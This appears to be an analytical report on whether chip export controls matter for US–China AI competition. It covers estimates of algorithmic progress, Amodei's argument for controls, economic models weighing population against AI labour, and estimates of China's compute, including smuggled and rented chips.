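The term b measures the quality of the algorithms, and k measures how much extra compute helps. Models in one family share a training recipe, so k can be estimated by comparing larger and smaller models within a family. Across three families from Meta, the average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given level of performance therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

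The yearly factor is very uncertain, with a full range of 1 to 50. The estimate is 4 for Meta's Llama 2 family and 20 for Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.1 is so different. A factor of 1 would mean no progress, which is hard to believe given the other evidence, but factors of 3 and 10 are both easy to defend.

In the same figures, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Algorithms contributed 0.3 units and compute the rest, so each accounted for roughly half. On this scale, a tenfold advantage in compute adds 0.39 units, about 70% of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

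*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found slower gains. Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of each year's public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment separates causes more cleanly than the historical estimates do, but its models used about a millionth of the compute of GPT-4. It also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

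### Amodei's case for controls

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the theory to export controls in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones in some respects. His essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argues that the controls had not failed and still mattered, contrary to what many commentators had concluded from DeepSeek's models.

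The argument starts from the observation that more training compute gives smoothly better results. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million. But the developer still spends the full $10 million to get a better model, because a smarter model is worth so much more. Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year and judged that DeepSeek's savings were roughly in line with this trend.

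Later in the essay, Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China could get them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China could not, the United States and its allies would lead at least temporarily, and perhaps for much longer if AI helped them build better AI. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, Amodei added that several companies would soon produce models as good as the existing ones cheaply, while the strongest developers, probably including DeepSeek, would spend far more on better ones.

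Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His argument should be judged on its premises, some of which are stronger than others.

The claim that developers use efficiency gains to build better models fits most of the record. Training compute kept growing more than fourfold a year while efficiency improved, which is hard to explain if developers were content to build equally capable models for less money. But the claim depends on developers' incentives, and it would no longer hold if better models stopped being worth their cost.

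The assumption that both countries get new methods at about the same time also seems reasonable for published work. Amodei expected both American and Chinese laboratories to adopt DeepSeek's innovations. The assumption is weaker for methods that companies keep secret.

The argument depends most on the claim about millions of chips, which is also the claim with the least support. Amodei gives no calculation for it. A million chips could be the number needed for a single enormous training run, or the total a company needs for training, research and serving customers. The controls would have a different effect in each case, and Anthropic's later figures make the first reading look doubtful.

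### Anthropic's training figures of December 2026

Nearly two years after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to a proposal from OpenAI for common limits on AI development. His paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), is not about China, but it credits recent gains in capability mainly to algorithmic progress. It also discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports this.

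GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. At 4.3-fold growth a year, a leading model three years later would use about 80 times as much, whereas these Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. Assuming a developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, it could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days with about 29,000 H100s. Amodei's essay mentions unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of that generation, some of them weaker versions, by early 2025. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to stop a large Chinese company from completing a training run of this size, but they could still stop it from doing many such runs or the research that makes one run so productive.

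The disclosure has some limits. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and in the forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Other companies may also rely more on scale. Our World in Data lists an estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The figures also exclude the compute used for the experiments that preceded the models. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

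If more compute had produced most of the recent gains, chip controls would hold China back directly, and a Chinese developer could do little to compensate without more chips. If better algorithms produced them, the outcome depends on how quickly methods spread, which chip controls do not govern. Suppose, in the lag formula, that efficiency grows twelvefold a year and compute only twofold, so that effective compute still grows 24-fold. A tenfold gap in chips again means a lag of 8.7 months, but a six-month delay in getting new methods adds 4.7 months to the lag instead of 3.4. Secrecy, security against theft and the movement of researchers would then matter more relative to chips.

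The figures are bad news for people worried about the spread of dangerous capabilities. backslashN noted that many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring the largest clusters, which works less well if smaller clusters can train frontier models.

### Diminishing returns

Amodei's argument also assumes that a lead in effective compute will continue to give a meaningful lead in capability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) dispute this in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argue that each further increase in compute improves a model less, so "meek" models built on small budgets will come close to the best models in capability. In their analysis, this happens even if the richest companies expand their compute exponentially faster than everyone else.

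Their model is about loss, a measure of how badly a system predicts the next token. Some of the loss is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable. The rest shrinks as compute grows, but ever more slowly. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the avoidable loss. If a laggard's avoidable loss is 1.00, a leader with ten times the effective compute has an avoidable loss of 0.70, a difference of 0.30. After both increase their effective compute a hundredfold, their avoidable losses are 0.49 and 0.34, and the difference is only 0.15. At the growth rates used earlier, the hundredfold increase would take about a year and a half.

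The laggard stays about 9 months behind throughout, but what it lacks matters less and less. Both sides of the debate can therefore be right about the lag and still disagree about whether the controls achieve anything.

The weak point is the assumption that the difference in usefulness shrinks with the difference in loss. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold advantage in compute always gives the same lead of 0.39 units, however much compute both sides have. That result depends on how they built their scale, and a unit at the top of it may not be as useful to a user as one at the bottom.

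Recent models also show that loss can fail to capture much of a model's capability. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards successful attempts. According to Radar Digital, the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

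Loss can also start falling faster without a matching acceleration in capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Measures of capability showed no comparable acceleration. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, and found that among those with equally good pretraining, newer ones were still improving about half as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole. Gundlach and colleagues offer evidence that loss tracks important capabilities, but a theory of pretraining can describe at most part of recent progress.

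According to Amodei, reinforcement learning gave companies that were behind a temporary chance to catch up. When the technique was new, spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could afford to build good reasoning models. Amodei expected that chance to disappear as spending rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

Even if Chinese and American models converged in quality, the country with more chips could do more work with them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the "meek models" argument to inference and finds that putting more compute into a single task usually brings diminishing returns. But an operator can also use extra compute to run more tasks, so a country with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model. The controls would then mainly limit the amount of AI labour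 available to China and have only a slight effect on its quality.

### Efficient methods that need compute

Another line of research suggests that the lag formula understates the laggard's disadvantage because it treats efficiency as independent of compute. Many methods are scale-dependent, meaning that they save more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model works on each token. In Davidson's made-up numbers, it saves about a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and three quarters at 10²⁵ FLOP.

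*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that methods that help equally at every scale account for only a small share of past gains, and that progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than smaller ones. This also undermines the idea of a single yearly rate of progress, since the measured rate depends on the size of the training run and on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they lacked the data to test for it.

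Patel and Han's explanation is that research on model design mainly helped by making large training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out, and many of the best-known innovations solve such problems. A developer with too few chips to run into these problems gains little from the solutions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute and are then useless until the developer gets more chips. Nobody suggests that this is literally true, but if it were, the controls would have a much stronger effect than the simple formula implies.

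The size of the effect is unclear. A Chinese developer with a fifth or a tenth of an American rival's compute still works at a far larger scale than the small experiments in which these methods look weak. In Davidson's worked example, which again uses invented figures, a company's new methods make training 3.3 times as efficient in this year's run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 2.5 times as efficient in a run a third that size. If the leader trained at the larger scale and the laggard at the smaller, sharing these methods would widen their gap in effective compute by about a third and add about a month to the lag.

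Finding new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this relationship, which Ryan Greenblatt proposed in an earlier model:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A laboratory with the same research labour as its rival but a tenth of the compute would make progress 35% as fast. To keep up, it would need about 6.6 times as much labour as its rival. If progress here means the growth rate of efficiency, and the leader's efficiency improves sixfold a year, the laggard's would improve only 1.9-fold by its own efforts. The gap in effective compute would then triple every year, even if both laboratories' chip supplies grew at the same rate.

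That is a worst case for China because it rules out all borrowing, and copying a published method takes far fewer experiments than discovering it. The exponents are also assumptions, and Tadepalli uses them to study one American company, not competition between countries. Still, the equation shows how chip controls could slow algorithmic progress itself. Anthropic may need so little compute for its final training runs because it used a great deal to work out how to do them, so Kaplan's figures do not by themselves show that chips matter less.

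### Evidence that would decide between the theories

AI companies are well placed to run experiments that could settle much of the argument about scale. Davidson proposes that a company train a model with this year's methods but last year's amount of compute, then work out how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match it. Repeating this at a tenth of the frontier scale would show how much a lagging developer gains by copying. The simple lag formula is a fair approximation if most of the saving remains at that scale, but it understates the disadvantage of having fewer chips if most of the saving disappears.

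A record of where important methods first appeared, and how much research compute their inventors had, would help show how much compute discovery requires. If American laboratories regularly adopted methods invented in Chinese ones, that would count against the view that invention depends heavily on chips. Published totals for the compute used in experiments, kept separate from final training runs, would help test the exponents in Tadepalli's equation.

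Testing the convergence theory requires measuring the lag in months separately from the difference in what models can do, preferably on tasks where models are still far from the maximum score. If the lag held steady while users became less willing to pay for the better model, Gundlach and colleagues would have the stronger case. A small difference in test scores would not be enough, because even a slight advantage might decide a contest between two models.

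## Theory: how population, GDP and AI labour combine

If Chinese and American developers had equally good AI, the balance of power would depend on what each country could do with it. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues in *A U.S.-China tech tie is a big win for China* that China would come out ahead because it has more people. Weinberg expects China to have more than three times the American population for decades. If each person there produced two thirds as much as an American, the Chinese economy would be twice as large:

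3 × ⅔ = 2

China could become the larger economy by spreading existing technology through its workforce, which Weinberg thinks is plausible and perhaps likely. It would not have to overtake the United States in technology. The United States has far fewer people, so it can keep the larger economy only by staying well ahead in output per person.

### Catch-up growth and budgets

A country behind the technological frontier can grow quickly by adopting what others have invented. According to Weinberg, about 23% of Chinese workers are in agriculture, compared with about 1.5% of American workers. The Chinese share was over 30% a decade ago. Each worker who moves from a small farm to a modern factory raises average output without any new discovery.

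On the IMF figures given earlier, China's output per person would have to double relative to America's to reach two thirds of the American level at purchasing power parity (PPP), and quadruple to reach it at market exchange rates. If it grew three percentage points a year faster than America's, this would take about 23 years at PPP and nearly 50 at market rates, although a stronger yuan would shorten the wait at market rates. AI could change both economies a great deal before then.

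China might also stop catching up. *China-AI forecasts*, a forum post written when Chinese models still trailed GPT-4, points out that most countries that reached middle income have stayed there. It counts only four economies that went from poor to rich in the last 70 years without depending on oil: South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong. According to the post, this is because a country can reach middle income by building infrastructure and light industry with standard technology, but needs new companies that compete at the frontier to go further. In China, the state protects some inefficient firms to avoid layoffs, and the *hukou* system of household registration makes it harder for rural people to settle in cities. The post acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to prove in such comparisons.

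National averages may matter less for AI than for the whole economy. A reply to the post notes that eight coastal provinces and municipalities have 480 million people and produce half of China's GDP. That is more people than live in the United States, and they have enough education and spending power to support advanced industries even if the interior remains poor.

Many people in the 1980s wrongly expected Japan to overtake the United States. Weinberg argues that China's case differs because Japan never had even half the American population and had already reached the technological frontier when it stalled. The point about population is sound, since Japan would have needed more than twice America's output per person to have the larger economy. The point about the technological frontier shows that China has room to grow, but not that it will keep growing.

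The last step in Weinberg's argument links GDP to power. Governments usually set defence and research budgets as a share of GDP, so a country with twice the GDP can spend twice as much at the same share. If China had twice the GDP of the United States and spent 3% of it on defence, the United States would have to spend 6% to match it. Weinberg compares this with the strain that military spending put on the Soviet economy. But shares of GDP are political choices, and Weinberg accepts that allies could make up some of the difference if they coordinated their science, supply chains and procurement.

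Weinberg argues that automation by AI does not change the conclusion, because China keeps its population advantage if people keep their jobs, and leading in AI matters even more if AI replaces most workers. Both cases may support Weinberg's call for more American research, but only the first supports the claim that a tie favours China. If AI does most of the work, a tie in the quality of AI could favour whichever country can run more of it.

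### A large population as a burden

Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist and former chief economist of the IMF, made the opposite case in *Will China supplant US hegemony?* (2018). He observed that many economists expected China's huge workforce to make it dominant, but also expected robots and AI to take most jobs. These expectations conflict. If machines drive production over the next century, China may have "too large a population to care for", and ageing will make caring for it harder.

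Rogoff also expected automation to weaken China's export-led growth, which relied on abundant factory labour. American manufacturing could grow in output, but not in jobs. Population alone had never determined dominance, since India had about as many people as China but was far poorer, and England had ruled much of the world without being the largest country.

Extra people are a burden in the sense that they use up part of a country's output, though they do not normally reduce the total. Suppose everyone needs goods worth 5,000 international dollars a year for a basic living. That would take 16% of China's GDP at PPP and 5% of America's. Subtracting these amounts leaves China's economy 1.2 times the size of America's instead of 1.4 times. The adjustment is modest today because most Chinese people produce far more than they need to live on. It would become large if AI pushed many of them out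 of work and the state had to support them.

Rogoff wrote before the chip controls and treated technological leadership as the main alternative to population. The article does not cover the case of a country that has the technology but too few machines to use it widely.

### Computing power as a workforce

That possibility is the subject of RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary that first appeared in ChinaTalk. It expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025 and argued that this would matter less than people thought. An economy's compute determines how many AI workers it can run, and the commentary credited the United States with roughly ten times as much as China. (Its own chart, which gives the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, implies a little over six times. Estimates of the actual gap vary.)

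The commentary compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many copies or try many other products, and each unit costs more. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A chip shortage therefore affects a single training run less than it affects the rest of the economy, where it limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve at home and abroad.

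On this view, a good Chinese model is weak evidence that the controls have failed. The argument assumes that there is enough useful work for all the chips and that companies are ready to adopt AI. A country whose companies adopt AI slowly gains little from a large stock of compute.

Any count of AI workers also needs a conversion rate. In October 2025 Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI used about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference and that its GPT-5 model generated around 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI then worked out how many tokens equal a person's working day in two ways:

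- A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. That gives about 80 million AI workers.
- GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. That gives 2.4 to 24 million.

Combining the methods gave a central estimate of 7 million AI workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The central estimate is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. A chip running all day would do 48 hours of work, as much as six people working eight hours each. Both estimates cover only tasks that AI can already do, so they do not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

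### When AI workers outweigh population

A simple calculation combines Weinberg's population advantage with RAND's compute advantage. It is illustrative, not a forecast. Let U be the number of American workers and C the number of Chinese workers, each of whom counts as w American workers. The United States runs A AI workers, and its compute is G times China's, so China runs A ÷ G. An AI worker counts as one American worker in either country. Total labour is equal when:

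U + A = w × C + A ÷ G

which gives:

A = (w × C − U) ÷ (1 − 1/G)

With 170 million American and 730 million Chinese workers, the United States needs this many AI workers to draw level:

| One Chinese worker counts as | Compute gap of 10:1 | Compute gap of 3:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 American worker | 620 million | 840 million |
| ⅔ of an American worker | 350 million | 475 million |
| ¼ of an American worker | 14 million | 19 million |

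The workforce figures are close to official ones, although they mix two definitions, labour force and employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives an American labour force of 170.7 million in October 2026, including 163.6 million with jobs. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives 725 million people in work at the end of 2025. Counting only employed people in both countries hardly changes the top row, but it raises the 14 million in the bottom row to about 20 million. That figure is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers, so slight changes in the data have a large effect on it.

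The weight given to each Chinese worker affects the result far more than the compute gap does. Narrowing the gap from 10:1 to 3:1 raises the number of AI workers the United States needs to overtake China by about a third, while counting each Chinese worker as equal to an American one, instead of as a quarter of one, raises it more than fortyfold. At a quarter, China's larger workforce counts for only slightly more than the American one, so a fairly small number of AI workers can put the United States ahead. A weight of a quarter is plausible, since GDP per employed person in China is about 31% of the American level at PPP and about 15% at market exchange rates. At 15%, the United States is already ahead without any AI workers.

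Weinberg also expects the weight to change. If Chinese workers' productivity rose from a quarter to two thirds of the American level, the United States would need 350 million AI workers instead of 14 million to match China. Whether population stays important therefore depends partly on whether Chinese productivity catches up before AI labour becomes abundant.

If each H100-equivalent chip runs 15 AI workers, 620 million AI workers would need about 41 million chips for inference alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's total AI compute at around 20 million H100-equivalents. The 14 million AI workers in the bottom row would need fewer than 1 million chips. However, Epoch AI's range for the conversion rate is so wide that 620 million AI workers might need anywhere from 1 million to more than 700 million chips.

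Controls that widen the gap do little to bring the crossover forward. With equal workers, widening it from 10:1 to 20:1 lowers the number of AI workers the United States needs only from 620 million to 590 million. The gap matters later, when AI workers far outnumber people. If the United States ran 10 billion AI workers, its total labour would be 5.9 times China's at a gap of 10:1, but only 2.5 times at 3:1.

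### Work that AI cannot do

Adding people and AI workers together assumes that they are perfect substitutes, so that either can do any job. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives conditions under which this would eventually be right. Restrepo, a Yale economist who discloses a role on an Anthropic advisory council, considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that enough compute can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work through machines. "Bottleneck" work is work the economy must expand in order to keep growing, such as producing energy. As compute grows without limit, AI takes on all of it, though not necessarily alone. Output then becomes a sum:

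output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace human workers) + a limited amount from other human work

Here A is the output from one unit of compute. People still add to total output, but only up to a limit. Compute's contribution has no such limit, so a fourfold advantage in population would account for a shrinking share of the total as compute grows.

Restrepo stresses that automation must be both possible and worthwhile. A country with scarce chips and cheap labour has good reason to leave more tasks to people, so counting missing AI workers could overstate China's loss from a chip shortage.

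Until AI can do all the bottleneck work, people and machines partly depend on each other. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0.5, making one input 1% cheaper relative to the other raises its relative use by only 0.5%. Perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity. When σ is below 1, plenty of one input cannot make up for a lack of the other, and the scarcest tasks are "weak links" that limit total output.

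Suppose people can do every task, AI can do half of them, and σ is 0.5. Then the function becomes:

output = 4 ÷ (1/X + 1/Z)

X is the number of workers, human or AI, on the tasks that AI can do, and Z is the number of people on the rest. The 4 makes output equal the number of workers when there is no AI. With 170 million American workers and no AI, each half of the tasks gets 85 million people and output is 170. If 100 million AI workers arrive, people move to the tasks that only they can do until each half has 135 million workers, and output is 270. The calculation so far assumes that AI workers are as productive as people on the tasks that AI can do.

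Once there are more than 170 million AI workers, every person is doing work that AI cannot do. Adding more AI workers still raises US output, but by less and less, and output can never exceed 4 × 170 = 680. If a Chinese worker counted as one American worker, China would produce 730 with no AI at all, and no number of AI workers would let the United States catch up.

With a Chinese worker counted as a quarter of an American one and a compute gap of 10:1, American output relative to Chinese output changes as follows:

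| American AI workers | Ratio if AI can do everything | Ratio if AI can do half of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 100 million | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 billion | 8.6 | 1.08 |
| 100 billion | 9.8 | 0.95 |

If AI can do every task, the ratio approaches the compute gap of ten. If it can do only half of them, the American lead peaks at about 2.2 and then disappears, because China eventually has enough AI for that half too. Human labour then limits both countries, and the one with more effective human labour is ahead. The share of tasks AI can do therefore determines whether the same growth in AI makes population almost irrelevant or decisive.

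The ceiling depends on σ and on the share s of tasks that only people can do:

highest possible output ÷ output without AI = (1/s)^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 4 if people are essential for half of the tasks and 100 if they are essential for a tenth. When σ is 0.8 and people are essential for half of the tasks, the ceiling is 32. If the ceiling is high, a compute advantage could matter for a long time.

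Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the past elasticity between capital and labour, which is related to σ but not the same. They also find that the share s has kept falling. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and machines had improved only at the tasks they already did, total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023.

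Their projections vary widely. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. The paper is a preliminary draft and relies on ChatGPT to judge which tasks industries automated and when. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that an earlier version projected output only about 4% higher by 2040. Coey attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks.

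Restrepo's model and the weak-links model are both internally consistent, and they differ mainly on when AI will be able to do the last essential tasks. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Until then, a large population remains valuable.

Physical work could well be a bottleneck. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States leads in AGI and has abundant AI thinking, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere. American AI companies would then earn the most by selling their services abroad, and other countries would build most of the new robots. The crossover calculation leaves out this kind of trade. If American AI could direct Chinese factories, China would need fewer chips of its own, although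 the United States could restrict these services as well as chips.

### Population and new ideas

A larger population can also raise output by producing more inventions. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, sets out the standard reasoning. An idea, unlike a machine, can be used by everyone at once, so each discovery raises output per person across the whole economy. More people make more discoveries, but discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates:

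growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ ÷ K^β

N is the population, K the stock of knowledge and α a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra people add to research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones cites estimates of about 3 for β when λ is 1. With those values, a country with four times as many people as its rival would in the long run have about 1.6 times (4^(1/3)) as much knowledge, if their populations grew at the same rate and neither learned from the other.

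But countries learn from each other. Jones notes that long-run living standards depend on the combined population of all the countries that create ideas. Chinese inventions can make Americans richer too, so China's size gives it a relative advantage only while it keeps its inventions to itself or applies them sooner.

Jones's main result is that if population keeps falling, new ideas eventually stop appearing and living standards stop rising. This is relevant to both countries because their birth rates are below replacement. If income per person initially grows 1% a year while population falls 1% a year, income per person ends up only 60–90% higher than today. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, it would stop at 2.7 times today's level.

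AI researchers could break this link. In Restrepo's model, once AI can do all scientific work, knowledge depends on compute instead of population and keeps growing while the population shrinks. If β were again 3, a lasting tenfold compute gap would give the leader about 2.2 times as much knowledge, as long as the knowledge did not spread. The leader could also run ten times as many AI workers.

Inside AI companies, the effect could come sooner. Epoch AI compares its figure of 7 million digital workers with the roughly 10,000 employees at frontier laboratories, not all of whom are researchers. If AI did the research, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would also have a tenth of its research labour. Under Tadepalli's equation, it would then progress 10% as fast as its rival, compared with 35% if the two had equal human staffs. Chip controls would therefore slow a laboratory more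 if AI did its research, unless people were still essential for some part of the work, such as choosing which hypothesis to test.

AI systems might also make ideas spread more slowly. In the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter argues that leaks and spying would decline if only AI systems held the important knowledge. Even a small nation could then outgrow the rest of the world, if it had a large enough head start and faced no attack or severe embargo. Forethought expects ideas to spread much more than this, because companies sell products that buyers can take apart.

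### Markets, data and taxes

Population also affects demand. Developing a model costs the same however many people use it, so a larger market lowers the cost per person. A $10 billion model would cost $7 per person in China and $29 per person in the United States. But companies need customers who can pay, and $10 billion is a larger share of GDP in China (0.05% at market rates) than in the United States (0.03%). At current incomes, the United States is the larger market for products sold at world prices. China would gain the advantage if Weinberg's catch-up happened, and either country can enlarge its market by exporting. RAND warns that a shortage of compute limits China's ability to offer AI services abroad.

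More users can also generate more data for improving products. This advantage also depends partly on chips, because a company must run a model for people before it can learn from how they use it. China's larger population does not give it a clear lead in training text. *China-AI forecasts* includes a comment that there is about a tenth as much data in Chinese as in English, though Chinese developers can also train on English text.

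Rogoff's worry about a population that the state must care for also depends on what the state can tax. In Restrepo's model, total wages do not fall below their level before AGI, but labour's share of GDP approaches zero because nearly all the growth goes to the owners of compute. If a government relied on taxing wages, its revenue would shrink relative to the economy. It could tax the owners of compute instead, but a country with few chips would have less of that income to tax. If human work remained a bottleneck, wages would take a growing share of income, and a large workforce would be a good tax base.

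Ageing is a more immediate pressure on China's public finances than automation. *China is Running Out of People* (2019), from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, an American think tank, responds to worries about ageing by pointing to China's rapid productivity growth. According to official Chinese figures, output per worker rose 6.1% in 2025, so GDP grew 5% even though the number of workers fell by about 1%. More AI and robots could help maintain that productivity growth as the workforce shrinks, which makes access to chips more valuable to China as it ages.

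## Estimates of how much computing power China has

The number of AI workers China can run depends on how many chips it can use, and nobody knows that number exactly. Chinese companies rarely disclose what they buy, smugglers hide what they sell, and cloud providers do not publish customer lists. The Chinese government announces a national total for computing capacity but does not say which chips it includes. Analysts therefore combine evidence from company accounts, court documents, press reports and satellite images, and guess the rest.

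Counting is easiest when a listed company sells the chip. Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from data-centre computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, but it does not consistently say how much came from each model. Epoch AI uses the company's remarks to investors to divide the revenue between models, then works out the number sold:

number of chips = revenue from the model ÷ average price

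Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on Nvidia's H20, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling. At about $12,000 each, that is 1.5 million chips, but only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is much slower at arithmetic than the H100.

### Adding up the supply

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. It adds up the chips that Chinese organisations had bought, smuggled, made or rented, in H100-equivalents:

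| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers publish accounts, but it depends heavily on the unit used. The 1.5 million H20s count for less than twice as much as the 116,000 H800s that Chinese companies bought before October 2023, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. The total excludes pending H200 orders.

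Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the compute from Chinese companies' chips, with about 1.25 million Ascend chips worth 700,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they add only 70,500 H100-equivalents, so chip counts can be a misleading measure of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese chipmakers delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Those would equal about 610,000 H100s if each were worth 0.37 of an H100, the average for Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count.

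The range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, comes from adding up the four low ends and the four high ends. The true figure could reach either extreme only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, so if their errors are unrelated, the 90% range for the total should be narrower. But the ranges for smuggling and renting are based partly on guesses, and such ranges are often too narrow.

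### Smuggled chips

The think tank CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. ChinaTalk counted each one as an H100, but CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s, so its estimate amounts to about 103,000 H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation for its estimate for 2025. It gave each uncertain input a range of plausible values, then had a computer pick a random value for each input and calculate the total 200,000 times. The median was 312,000 H100-equivalents, and 90% of the results fell between 176,000 and 565,000. This method shows how uncertainties combine, but it can't correct a bad guess about an input. After prosecutors revealed one smuggling case involving servers worth about $2.5 billion, ChinaTalk raised its lower bound for smuggling, which increased the median from 240,000 to 312,000.

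Epoch AI's later study puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations alleging that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It adjusts for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and scales the figure up on the assumption that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered. The second estimates the size of the market from reports about sellers and their volumes. The two medians were 530,000 and 700,000.

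Epoch AI's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Using Epoch AI's figure would raise ChinaTalk's total only from 2.8 million to about 3 million. The practical value of smuggled chips is less certain, because Nvidia would not service them and a large cluster needs regular repairs.

### Chips rented abroad

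Rented computing power is the largest item in the count and the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. It ran another simulation, using reports and tender documents for known sites and a multiplier for unreported ones. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

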